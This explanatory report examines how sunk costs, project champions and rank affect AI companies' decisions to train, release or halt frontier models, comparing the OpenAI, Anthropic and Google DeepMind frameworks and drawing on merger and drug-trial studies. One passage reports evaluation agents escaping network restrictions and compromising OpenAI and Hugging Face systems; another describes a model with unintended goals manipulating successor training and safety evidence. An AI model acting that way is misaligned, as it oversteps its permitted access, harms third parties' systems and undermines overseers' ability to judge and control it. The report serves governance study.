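# How advocacy, rank and sunk costs affect AI companies' decisions to release or halt models

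## How AI companies decide to train, release or halt a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. For each model, the company makes a series of go/no-go decisions, which are decisions to proceed, delay or stop. It decides whether to start the training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a model or a new version of it. It also decides whether to continue the run after a worrying test, and whether staff and the public may use the result. Most of the leading companies have published a safety framework, a set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The frameworks also set out who makes these decisions, some more clearly than others.

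A company makes a false go when it continues a project that should have ended, and a false stop when it ends one that should have continued. Organisations use gates and stop criteria to limit both errors. A gate is a fixed point at which a project needs a go/no-go decision before it may continue. A stop criterion is a result, written down in advance, that requires the project to pause or end. If a project has gates but no stop criteria, the people at the gate decide what counts as a bad result after they have seen it.

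Some ordinary features of organisations make a false go more likely. A champion, someone who promotes a project inside the organisation and gains if it proceeds, can persuade others to trust the project more than the evidence justifies. Differences in rank can keep a junior employee's objection from changing a senior employee's decision. People may also continue a project because they do not want its sunk costs, the money, time and effort they can no longer recover, to have been wasted.

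Competition between companies is a separate pressure that even an unbiased decision-maker would feel, because a rival may release a similar model whatever the company does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) rests partly on the argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument may be wrong, but showing that the person making it is attached to a project does not refute it. An agreement among companies to slow down together could ease competitive pressure, but it would leave each project's champion in place. Giving the decision to someone other than the champion would not change when rivals release their models.

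### From test runs to release

Before training a large model, researchers train much smaller ones to compare designs and data and to forecast how the large model will perform. These runs cost a small fraction of the main one, so abandoning the plan at this point wastes little. They also reveal little about danger, because small models mostly lack the abilities that worry people. But the company may have contracted for computing capacity long before, and cancelling one model does not cancel those contracts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, with many of the commitments extending years ahead.

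In the main training run, the model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, and the bill grows with each day of computation. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way, so pausing is technically easy. The team can resume from the last checkpoint, though it cannot recover the computing time it has used. The team still has mostly indirect evidence about risk. It can test a checkpoint, but the model has not yet had the further training that makes it useful, and the test may miss abilities that appear later. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff treat any single round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

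Further training turns this raw model into a working assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The model now runs code and uses tools, so training and testing can do harm that a review at public release would come too late to prevent. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

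OpenAI has since tightened this stage. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on the rules to implement this. By November it was training models offline, with monitors that halt the work automatically if a model reaches the internet, and it could cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*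 (2026). The cutoff limits further damage but cannot reverse what a model has already done to someone else's servers.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. By this stage the company has paid for most of the training. It also knows much more about the model, because safety teams have tested a nearly finished version and staff see how it behaves in daily work. The company can still withdraw the model, but the code, analyses and training data that the model has produced are harder to withdraw, especially if they have been used to build its successor. Anthropic tracks a version of this problem, in which a model with unintended goals, used heavily at an AI company, could manipulate the training of later models and the evidence that people use to judge their safety.

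By the time a model is ready for public release, the company has little left to spend before it starts earning money from it. That can be a sound reason to release it, provided the risk is acceptable. The company can shut off access later if it runs the model on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies.

Companies therefore learn about a model's risks late, after they have spent most of the money. A company that waits until release to decide whether to stop has the best evidence it will have, but stopping then also disappoints the most people. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want companies to record the earlier ones that made it inevitable, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor.

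### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, Anthropic's from July 2026 and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models, from April 2026.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board of directors | Public releases, some internal agents, and training where OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
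| Anthropic | Internal experts, through a risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval one type of argument requires | Public models and higher-risk internal ones |
| Google | Internal and external experts, "as needed" | An "appropriate governance function" for low-risk releases | Nobody named in the rules for accepting risk | Public releases and, for some capabilities, high-risk internal use |

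OpenAI runs automated tests on a model and uses the results in a report on its capabilities. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity or in AI self-improvement. If it has, a second report describes the safeguards, and the group recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protection. The chief executive or a designee then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk.

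The group has little independence on paper. OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without it. OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster" and wants its recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Members who often object depend for reappointment on the people who heard their objections. The status of the staff beneath the group is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026, but OpenAI insists that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

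During training, OpenAI's rules apply only when its own forecasts point to a possible severe risk, and only at a checkpoint it selects. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is close to a stop criterion. However, whether a model has reached the threshold is a "holistic judgment", and the chief executive makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified Astra as the company's first Critical model in September 2026, when OpenAI had already begun rewriting the framework.

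In May OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion to its older framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers models that the company has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved for continued development and internal use". That sentence omits the approver, so readers have to consult the older framework to find out who decides.

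At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how development and deployment should proceed. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that chooses part of the board. Those two bodies must approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. Otherwise, a report biased by a model's advocate or by money already spent needs only the two officers' approval, although the Trust can ask for an outside review. The policy contains no rule for a disagreement between the officers.

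Anthropic's procedure also depends more on the calendar than on the model. The company publishes risk reports every three to six months. It may begin using a model internally between two reports and explain in the next one how it made that decision. If it determines that such a model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The officer approves "relevant" development decisions, but the policy doesn't specify a point in a training run at which anyone must decide. The first version of the policy was stricter about pausing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current version requires a delay only in scenarios that depend on what competitors are doing, though Anthropic (2026)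 clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

Google DeepMind's rules are the vaguest about who decides. The "appropriate governance function" can let a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, go ahead without the full capability assessment. For general release, according to ConductAtlas's summary of the framework, an "appropriate corporate governance body" approves a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. The rules for accepting risk use "we" rather than naming an officer. Google added a governance section in April 2026, but the newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes it as thin and the framework as still reliant on internal judgment.

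Google is more exact about which stages its requirements cover. If a model could help people carry out attacks, safeguards on its use must bring the risk to an acceptable level before external deployment. Google states that internal deployment and further development do not need these safeguards. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development. Google requires security against theft of the model at every stage, though it may decide that a lower level than the recommended one is enough.

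### How much the written rules commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, and they based their 65 weighted criteria on established practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a score, quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion, so that others can check their judgement. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%; the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

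The median company fell furthest short of the combined best practices in governance, the part of a framework that covers who decides and who checks, scoring 20% against 75%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role with little detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" even for major steps such as pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final go/no-go decision or can veto it.

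These scores rate documents, so they could miss a working risk committee that a company has never described in public. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the scoring is subjective and checks whether commitments are present, not how good they are. The ratings also predate Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 and Google's new governance section. The complaint about unclear final decisions fits Google's current rules better than OpenAI's. OpenAI's rules clearly let the chief executive decide, and their weakness is that nobody below the board can refuse that decision.

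### What outsiders know about internal deployment

Outsiders know least about the decisions that companies make before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, said that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent". It quoted the International AI Safety Report, the work of 96 experts, as saying that very little is publicly known about internal deployments. It added that companies might be using their strongest models with minimal scrutiny, but that there was no public evidence either way. The paper also reviewed more than 20 laws and bills from the United States and the European Union and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could be read to cover internal use. It proposed that each company create a board to oversee internal deployment decisions and a team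 to enforce the rules through monitoring and human review.

California's SB-53 now requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover internal deployment. It sets fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. But in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) still list both setting acceptable risk and making deployment decisions as areas with unsolved problems.

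Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for disclosures that a company could make before those problems are solved. A company that claims someone inside it can say no should name that person (a title or a committee is not enough) and give the date the arrangement took effect, a number that others can measure, and an example of a stop that it has used or tested under independent observation. They would accept an honest statement that it has never stopped anything. The number they value most is how many decisions changed after a challenge. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy commits the company to publish that number, and without it an outsider cannot tell a review where objections count from one that every project passes.

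## How money and time already spent make firms carry on

A nearly complete model may cost very little to finish, so every project could pass even an unbiased review. Judging whether past spending has distorted a decision requires knowing what an unbiased company would have done.

### When carrying on is the right choice

An unbiased company compares only what is still to come. Let p be the project's chance of success, V the value of success, C the cost that remains, and A the value of the best alternative use of the same people, money and equipment. The company should continue if

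pV − C > A

The rule leaves out past spending, S, because it is the same whether the company continues or stops. On average, the company ends up with pV − C − S if it continues and A − S if it stops, so S cancels out. Rearranging the rule shows that continuing is justified only if the chance of success, p, exceeds (A + C) / V.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and produces a model worth $2 billion if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the company's alternative is also worth nothing. Before the run starts, the chance of success must exceed 50% for the run to be worth funding. With $500 million left to spend, it must exceed 25%, and with $100 million left, only 5%. If a bad test result at that point cuts the chance of success to 10%, the company should still finish the run, even though it would never have started a project with those odds. It would be paying $100 million for a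 one-in-ten chance of $2 billion, which is worth $200 million on average. Someone who saw only the bad test and the decision to continue could easily mistake this for stubbornness.

A company may therefore approve almost every project at a late gate without being biased. But if the team and its computers could earn $300 million on another model, p must exceed 0.2 to justify continuing, even with only $100 million left to pay. If a rival's release then halves the value of success to $1 billion, p must exceed 0.4. V and C cover only the company's own gains and costs, so harm to outsiders does not affect the answer unless the company chooses to count it.

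The rule also depends on an accurate estimate of the remaining cost. Suppose the team in the example has spent $900 million, says that another $100 million will finish the job, spends it, and then makes the same request again. With p at 0.1, each request passes. After ten rounds, the company has spent another $1 billion on a one-in-ten chance of $2 billion. The error is in the forecasts, since nobody has counted a sunk cost. It is closer to optimism bias, which is overestimating the chance that one's own project will succeed. A reviewer could catch it by comparing the team's earlier forecasts with what happened.

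A project's supporters have a reason to spend early, because a project is easier to approve when less money is needed to finish it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed. By the time they challenged the licence, the executive said, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer treat this as an appeal to irrational thinking, but it could also sway a rational official, because a nearly finished plant costs much less to complete than one that exists only on paper. In the same way, a company that spends heavily before its safety review makes approval easier to justify, even if none of the reviewers is biased.

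### What remains to be called bias

Past spending biases a decision if it changes the answer while p, V, C and A stay the same. It can also bias the decision less visibly, by changing what people believe about p.

One explanation is self-justification, since stopping means admitting that the earlier spending achieved nothing, and the person who approved it has the most to admit. Arkes and Blumer think people mainly want to avoid looking wasteful. They asked students to imagine owning a printing company that had just spent $200,000 when a bankrupt competitor offered it a press for $10,000. The press would work 50% faster than the company's current one at about half the cost. When told the company had spent the $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students bought the press. When told it had spent the money on a new press, only 43 of 81 did, although the proportional improvement was the same.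 Sunk costs can keep people from switching to something better, such as a new model design that would make a half-trained model redundant.

Loss aversion, the tendency for losses to hurt more than equal gains please, also encourages firms to continue, because stopping turns a possible loss into a certain one. Arkes and Blumer also draw on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people value gains and losses, in which each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. As an illustration, if pain grew with the square root of the loss in millions of dollars, the first $100 million lost would cause 10 units of pain. For someone who had already lost $900 million, losing another $100 million would add only about 1.6 units, so they would be more willing to risk it for a chance to recover their losses.

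An executive may also fear that investors will read a cancellation as a sign of failure. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) models this with good and bad managers whom investors cannot tell apart. Bad managers tend to take longer over each stage of a project, so dropping a delayed project may damage a manager's reputation and pay. A manager who carries on for this reason may be judging their own interests correctly while the company bears the cost. Teaching such a manager about sunk costs would not help, because they have not made a mistake.

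Carrying on may be reasonable even when the remaining cost is not low. Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie argue that people often have no settled preference between two options, and that after picking one they have good reason to stay with it, for consistency and stability. IESE's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) illustrates the idea with the Lisa, a $10,000 Apple computer that failed after its launch in 1983 but whose graphical interface went into the Macintosh. The argument is plausible for a choice between two research directions of similar promise, but less so when new evidence has made one of them clearly worse. The Lisa is also a weak example, because the ordinary rule already counts whatever engineers will learn from finishing as part of V. Choosing examples after they have led to a success also leaves out the failed products that led to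 nothing.

### What experiments have found

Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after bad news about it. In the best-known experiment on it, which Barry Staw published in 1976, business students played an executive allocating research money between a company's two divisions. Some students chose which division would get the first $10 million, while others read that a predecessor had chosen. They all then learned how that division had done and divided a further $20 million between the two. Students who had personally chosen a division that then did badly gave it an average of about $13 million of the new money. The averages were between $8 million and $10 million in the other three groups, where the division had done well, a predecessor had chosen it, or both.

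Researchers who repeated Staw's experiment have had uneven results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. Being responsible for a failing choice may well cause escalation in some settings, but Staw's result is too fragile to support a general claim about executives.

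In one experiment, Arkes and Blumer tested the effect of past spending by selling season tickets to the first 60 buyers at a university theatre, randomly charging them either the full $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. All the buyers had asked for a season ticket before hearing about the discount, so those who paid full price were not keener on theatre. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays the groups did not differ significantly, so the effect, if real, wore off. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the early difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided test.

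Their most quoted experiment is closer to a company's decision to continue or stop a project. Students imagined running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a faster and far more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the funds to finish the plane. In a second version, the company had spent nothing on the plane, and an employee proposed using its last $1 million of research funds to build one. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

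The gap is very large, but bias need not explain all of it. In the first version, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, while in the second it pays for an entire plane that may be much cruder. To address this, Arkes and Blumer raised the second budget to $10 million. Again 10 of 60 agreed, but the remaining cost was now ten times as high as in the first version. Neither comparison holds both V and C constant. Arkes and Blumer concede that their more complicated stories allow other explanations, and they rely on the overall pattern.

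They also asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. The average estimate was 41 out of 100 when the company had already invested and 34 when it had not. This comparison has the same flaw, since a $10 million plane may be more likely to succeed than a $1 million one. But if part of the difference comes from sunk costs, a committee could apply the continuation rule correctly and still make a false go, because people who had already invested in the project gave it too high an estimate of p.

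Studying sunk costs did not seem to protect students from the bias. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine they had booked two ski trips for the same weekend, one for $100 and one for $50, with no refund on either. The $50 trip was likely to be more fun, but 33 of the 61 students in the first group chose the $100 trip. In a later test, 20 of 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that term chose the $100 trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

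A more recent experiment avoids the problem with the plane example by making one option plainly better. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to swap it for a better one. Most people accepted, so the bias is far from universal, but 23% kept the lottery they had earned. About a third of the effect came from the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more because they own it.

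### Companies that paid more than they expected

Sunk-cost bias is harder to find in company records. A firm that paid a high price for something probably expected a lot from it, and those expectations may be a good reason to keep it. To separate the two, researchers need differences in past spending that are unrelated to the project's merits.

*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) examines mergers in which the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares. The companies agree on that number before the deal closes, so if a rising stock market lifts the buyer's shares in the meantime, the price in dollars rises too. In an invented example, a buyer promises 10 million shares worth $50 each, or $500 million. If the market lifts the shares by 8% before closing, the buyer pays $540 million for the same business. Guenzel used only the changes that came from the market as a whole, because news about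 the deal might move the buyer's own share price. He then checked which acquired businesses the buyers later sold.

UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* describes Guenzel's study of acquisitions between 1980 and 2016, which had a final dataset of 558 observations. Guenzel compared deals at the 25th and 75th percentiles of market-driven price changes, which were 8.5 percentage points apart. Buyers at the 75th percentile were 8–9% less likely to sell the business later, relative to the usual rate of sale. That is about the same effect as an improvement in the company's stock performance after the merger from the 50th to the 65th percentile.

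A rising market might also change something else that makes a business worth keeping. To check, Guenzel looked at market movements that did not change what the buyer paid, either because the deal had already closed or because its terms fixed the price in dollars. These movements did not predict whether the buyer later sold the business. The effect was also 30–50% smaller once the chief executive who had led the acquisition stepped down. A successor inherits a business bought at the same price but does not have to defend the purchase.

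The buyer hands over the same number of shares whatever the market does, so the test works only if managers think of the price in dollars, as Guenzel assumes they do. He could not calculate precisely how much the delayed sales cost shareholders, because companies publish too little about sale prices and the cash each business generates.

### Drug trials that ran late

Guenzel and Liu applied the same approach to research projects. Drug companies test a new drug on people in three phases, from small safety trials to large trials of whether it works, and decide after each phase whether to pay for the next. In the United States they must also list a trial's expected end date in a public register, so Guenzel and Liu could measure how late each trial finished and see whether the company then continued the project.

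The study covered 11,228 projects from US-based companies, counting each combination of a drug and a disease as one project. All had completed a Phase I or Phase II trial and met its goals. The trials finished nearly a year late on average, with a median delay of three months. Companies ended 31% of the projects before the next phase.

Drug companies were less likely to end a project when a completed phase had been delayed longer. When the delay was one standard deviation longer, the chance of ending the project fell by 4.4 percentage points from the 31% base. The median delay, three months, lowered it by about 0.6 points, so the effect is small for a typical project. The delay is a sunk cost and does not make the next phase cheaper, so it cannot justify continuing as a low remaining cost can. If anything, it should count against the drug, which will have less time on the market before its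 patent expires.

A trial might run late because researchers were learning something useful, and a company would then be right to continue. Guenzel and Liu therefore looked for delays caused by competition from other trials nearby, which makes patients, staff and equipment harder to get. For each postal area, they estimated how many patients a year all the trials there were enrolling. They measured how much this total changed between the year a trial began and the year it ended, relative to the area's average. They used the largest change among the trial's sites, because a trial cannot finish until its last results are in. An increase of one standard deviation in this congestion measure was associated with almost four extra months of delay. Guenzel and Liu then repeated their main analysis using only the part of each delay that congestion predicted, and found an effect of similar size.

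This works only if congestion affects the company's decision through delay alone. Congestion was unrelated to 26 measures of hospital quality, which is evidence against the possibility that crowded sites are better hospitals with more reliable results. The result also held when Guenzel and Liu recalculated congestion using only trials for other diseases, a check they needed because a boom in research on one disease could both fill the clinics and make its drugs more valuable. Neither delay nor congestion was related to the number of doses tested or to outside estimates of the drug's chance of approval, and delay was unrelated to expected sales.

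The congestion measure still has a weakness. When a trial runs late, the area around it has more years to fill up, so congestion may partly result from the delay it is supposed to explain. Another test uses exchange rates instead. When a foreign currency rises against the dollar, trials in that country unexpectedly cost an American company more. An increase of one standard deviation in cost from this source lowered the chance of termination by 1.75 points. Congestion and exchange rates are so different that it is unlikely both happened to favour the better drugs.

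Small firms may instead persist because they have nothing else to work on. Guedj and Scharfstein, in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Firms that had never developed a successful drug were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from Phase I to Phase II, and their Phase II results were much less promising. But a lack of other projects did not explain the effect of delay that Guenzel and Liu found. The average company in their sample had 136 projects, and the effect was nearly the same among companies with more than ten. Shortage of money did not explain it either.

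Delay had about twice the effect when the same chief executive led the company at the start and end of the trial phase. This difference had a p-value of 0.057, just above the conventional 0.05 limit, so on its own it would be suggestive at best, but the similar pattern in mergers strengthens the evidence. The effect of delay was also stronger among chief executives whose wealth depended more on the share price, which fits the idea that they fear what investors will think. It was no weaker among older executives, who have less of a career left to protect, so Guenzel and Liu suspect that personal reluctance to admit a loss also plays a part.

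The extra persistence displaced other work. After a one-year delay caused by congestion, a company started about one fewer new project over the following year, compared with a median of four, and most of the lost projects concerned other diseases. The effects on patients were mixed. Among drugs for rare diseases, which often have no other treatment, a six-month delay raised the chance that the drug reached the market by 1.5 percentage points, from just over 10%. Each month of delay was associated with about 1% more reports of harmful side effects after a drug's launch, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so it is unclear whether the additional drugs were more dangerous.

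*The Review of Financial Studies* has since accepted the paper, according to Marius Guenzel's Wharton page. The study is much better evidence than the student experiments because it looked at real companies making expensive decisions. But it covers only trials that had met their goals, so it does not show whether companies that have spent more also give less weight to an outright bad result, such as a failed safety test.

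### Training runs and computing contracts

For an AI company, the hardest part of applying the rule is deciding what counts as a remaining cost. C should include only what the company would save by stopping. If a contract obliges it to pay for computers whether or not it stops, that money is already sunk, even if the bill is not due until next year. But the computers can do other work, and the value of that work belongs in A.

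If $80 million of the $100 million left to pay in the invented run is for computers under a contract the company cannot cancel, stopping would save only $20 million. If the computers would then stand idle, p need only exceed 0.01 to justify continuing. If another team could use them for work worth $80 million, the threshold returns to 0.05, and if that work would be worth $300 million, it rises to 0.16. A manager's argument that the computers are already paid for therefore supports continuing with this model only to the extent that the company has no other use for them.

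Stopping all frontier training at once would remove the most obvious other use for the machines. The company could still run its existing models for customers, do safety research or rent the machines out, though possibly to a rival. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors in AI are betting on speed and will not let the companies slow down. They may be right, but this pressure is not necessarily a sunk-cost bias. If a company needs revenue from its next model to pay its computing bills, the risk of bankruptcy is a future cost that an unbiased decision-maker would also count. Reminding executives to ignore past spending would not help with that problem, but a way to renegotiate the computing contracts would.

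A company can usually pause work on a model instead of finishing or scrapping it. Suppose the probability of success, p, is 0.3, finishing costs $100 million, and a $10 million test would show for certain whether the model will succeed. Waiting for the test lowers the value of success from $2 billion to $1.9 billion. Continuing at once is worth $500 million on average, while pausing is worth $530 million because the company avoids finishing a failure. If only $20 million is left to spend, continuing is worth $580 million and pausing $554 million. Further testing close to release saves the company too little money to pay for itself, so the case for it rests almost entirely on the harm it might prevent.

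AI companies may be more exposed to the bias than drug companies in one respect. In both the merger and the drug data, past costs had less influence after a new chief executive took over. The average drug trial in Guenzel and Liu's sample lasted about three years, long enough for some companies to change leaders. A training run is far shorter, so the chief executive who approved it will usually still be in charge when the company decides whether to release the model. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has a say in that decision.

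None of these studies measured sunk-cost bias inside an AI company, and it would be a mistake to apply their percentages to one. A comparable study would need the planned and actual dates and costs of many training runs, including abandoned ones, but AI companies have no public register like the one for drug trials. With that data, researchers could look for delays unrelated to a model's quality, such as a power failure or a late delivery of chips, and ask whether companies were more willing to release models delayed in this way. Even with full access, they might not get a clear answer, because Guenzel and Liu needed thousands of projects to detect an effect of four percentage points, and the leading AI companies have trained far fewer frontier models.

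## How project champions shape the evidence

The continuation rule depends on p, the chance of success, and the people who apply it usually get their estimate of p from the team building the product. If that team has a champion, the estimate can be too high even if every sentence in the team's report is true. Reviewers may then add their own error, champion bias, by giving the project too much credit because of who promotes it.

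### How true reports can mislead

A champion can shape the evidence by choosing the test. Suppose a project needs another $500 million, would return $2 billion if it succeeded, and uses people and equipment that would be worth $500 million elsewhere. Under the rule, the project should continue only if p, its probability of success, exceeds 0.5. Before testing, everyone agrees that p is 0.4. The standard test passes 90% of projects that would succeed and 50% of those that would fail, so a pass raises p to 0.55 and the project should continue. An easier test passes 95% of the good projects and 90% of the bad ones, so a pass raises p only to 0.41. If the champion picks the easier test, the project passes, and the reviewers read the result as if it came from the standard test, they will approve a project they should have ended.

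Repeating the standard test weakens the evidence by much the same amount. If chance affects each attempt independently and the team can try three times, 87.5% of bad projects will pass at least once, and a pass then raises p only to 0.43. Reviewers can correct for the failed attempts only if they know about them.

A model's scores also depend on the test conditions. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's Astra scored 99.9% on an Arc Prize Foundation benchmark with a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools a model can use during a task) and 63% with the benchmark's standard harness. Both scores are accurate, but a champion would prefer the higher one because the benchmark measures performance. In a test for dangerous abilities, a champion would prefer the weaker harness, since a lower score would make the model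 look safer.

A project's timetable limits which problems its tests have time to reveal. *Por qué es tan difícil matar un mal proyecto* (Royer, 2003), the Spanish edition of a Harvard Business Review article, describes how the French lens maker Essilor kept to its launch schedule by cutting a durability test from two years to six months, so a lens that began to fail after a year would have passed.

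Ambiguous results can be interpreted favorably. When Essilor's lens sold badly, some managers blamed a defect that made its layers separate and expected to fix it soon. But most of the market had never heard of the defect, so it could hardly explain the weak demand.

A team can also loosen its success criteria. Alacrita, a consultancy that reviews drug projects for investors and companies, has seen teams accept two doses a day when the plan required one, or an injection into a vein instead of a muscle. Each concession may be reasonable, but it makes the drug less valuable, so the team should lower V and recalculate. A newsletter summary of Klingebiel's *Research: How to Get Better at Killing Bad Projects* (2021) describes large companies with well-established gates that are tempted to fudge requirements this way. The temptation is greatest with requirements about future users, which are vaguer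 than the technical ones.

Finally, the champion presents the case, and the story they tell can make a project harder to stop. *You Have Chosen … Poorly* (Shaywitz, 2022) discusses one form of this, which the biotechnology investor David Grainger calls narrative bias. A small drug company attracts investors with a story, such as its mastery of a new technology, and then hesitates to drop its leading drug after bad data because that would damage the story. A champion's record of success can be just as persuasive. Research by Luis Huete of IESE Business School, cited in McKinsey Quarterly, found that people and companies with such a record have more trouble ending projects because they come to believe that anything will work if everyone tries hard enough.

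Companies still need champions. A new project has little objective evidence in its favour, so someone has to believe in it before the data justify it, and Royer thinks innovations rarely start otherwise. Alacrita makes a similar point about start-ups, which would struggle to recruit people who dwelt on an early drug's single-digit percentage chance of approval. Champions also tend to know their projects best. Grainger wants companies to judge each drug separately, without loyalty to a research area, but Shaywitz replies that years of work in one area, including its failures, give people judgement that outsiders lack. Excluding every enthusiast from a review would remove some of that knowledge as well as the bias.

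### What drug developers say they see

In a 2023 study in *Drug Discovery Today*, Bieske, Zinner and colleagues reported an online survey of 92 practitioners at pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies about 13 biases in decisions on which projects to fund. Most respondents had seen a wide range of these biases in decisions they took part in. The five they saw most often were confirmation bias, champion bias, misaligned incentives, consensus bias and groupthink.

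The study defined champion bias as assuming that a project will succeed because its champion succeeded before, or as giving the champion's personal view too much weight. Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, would make both worse. Consensus bias is a leader's tendency to overestimate how much the group agrees. Groupthink occurs when the group itself pursues agreement at the expense of good sense. Respondents also named biases not on the study's list, including a fear of challenging authority.

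To counter these biases, respondents mostly used expert input, diverse teams and rewards for truth-seeking (working to find out early whether a project deserves to continue). We can't tell from their answers whether any of these measures work.

The survey measures perceptions, so it cannot show how often champion bias changed a decision or how much money it wasted. A respondent who lost an argument may remember the winner as a biased champion. The ranking may also favor biases that are easy to notice. The sunk-cost fallacy was among the 13 biases but missed the top five, perhaps because people in a meeting can notice a persuasive colleague but not the effect that Guenzel and Liu detected. Alacrita's consultants, who see projects from outside, say they encounter optimism bias most often. They recommend regular outside reviews and also sell them.

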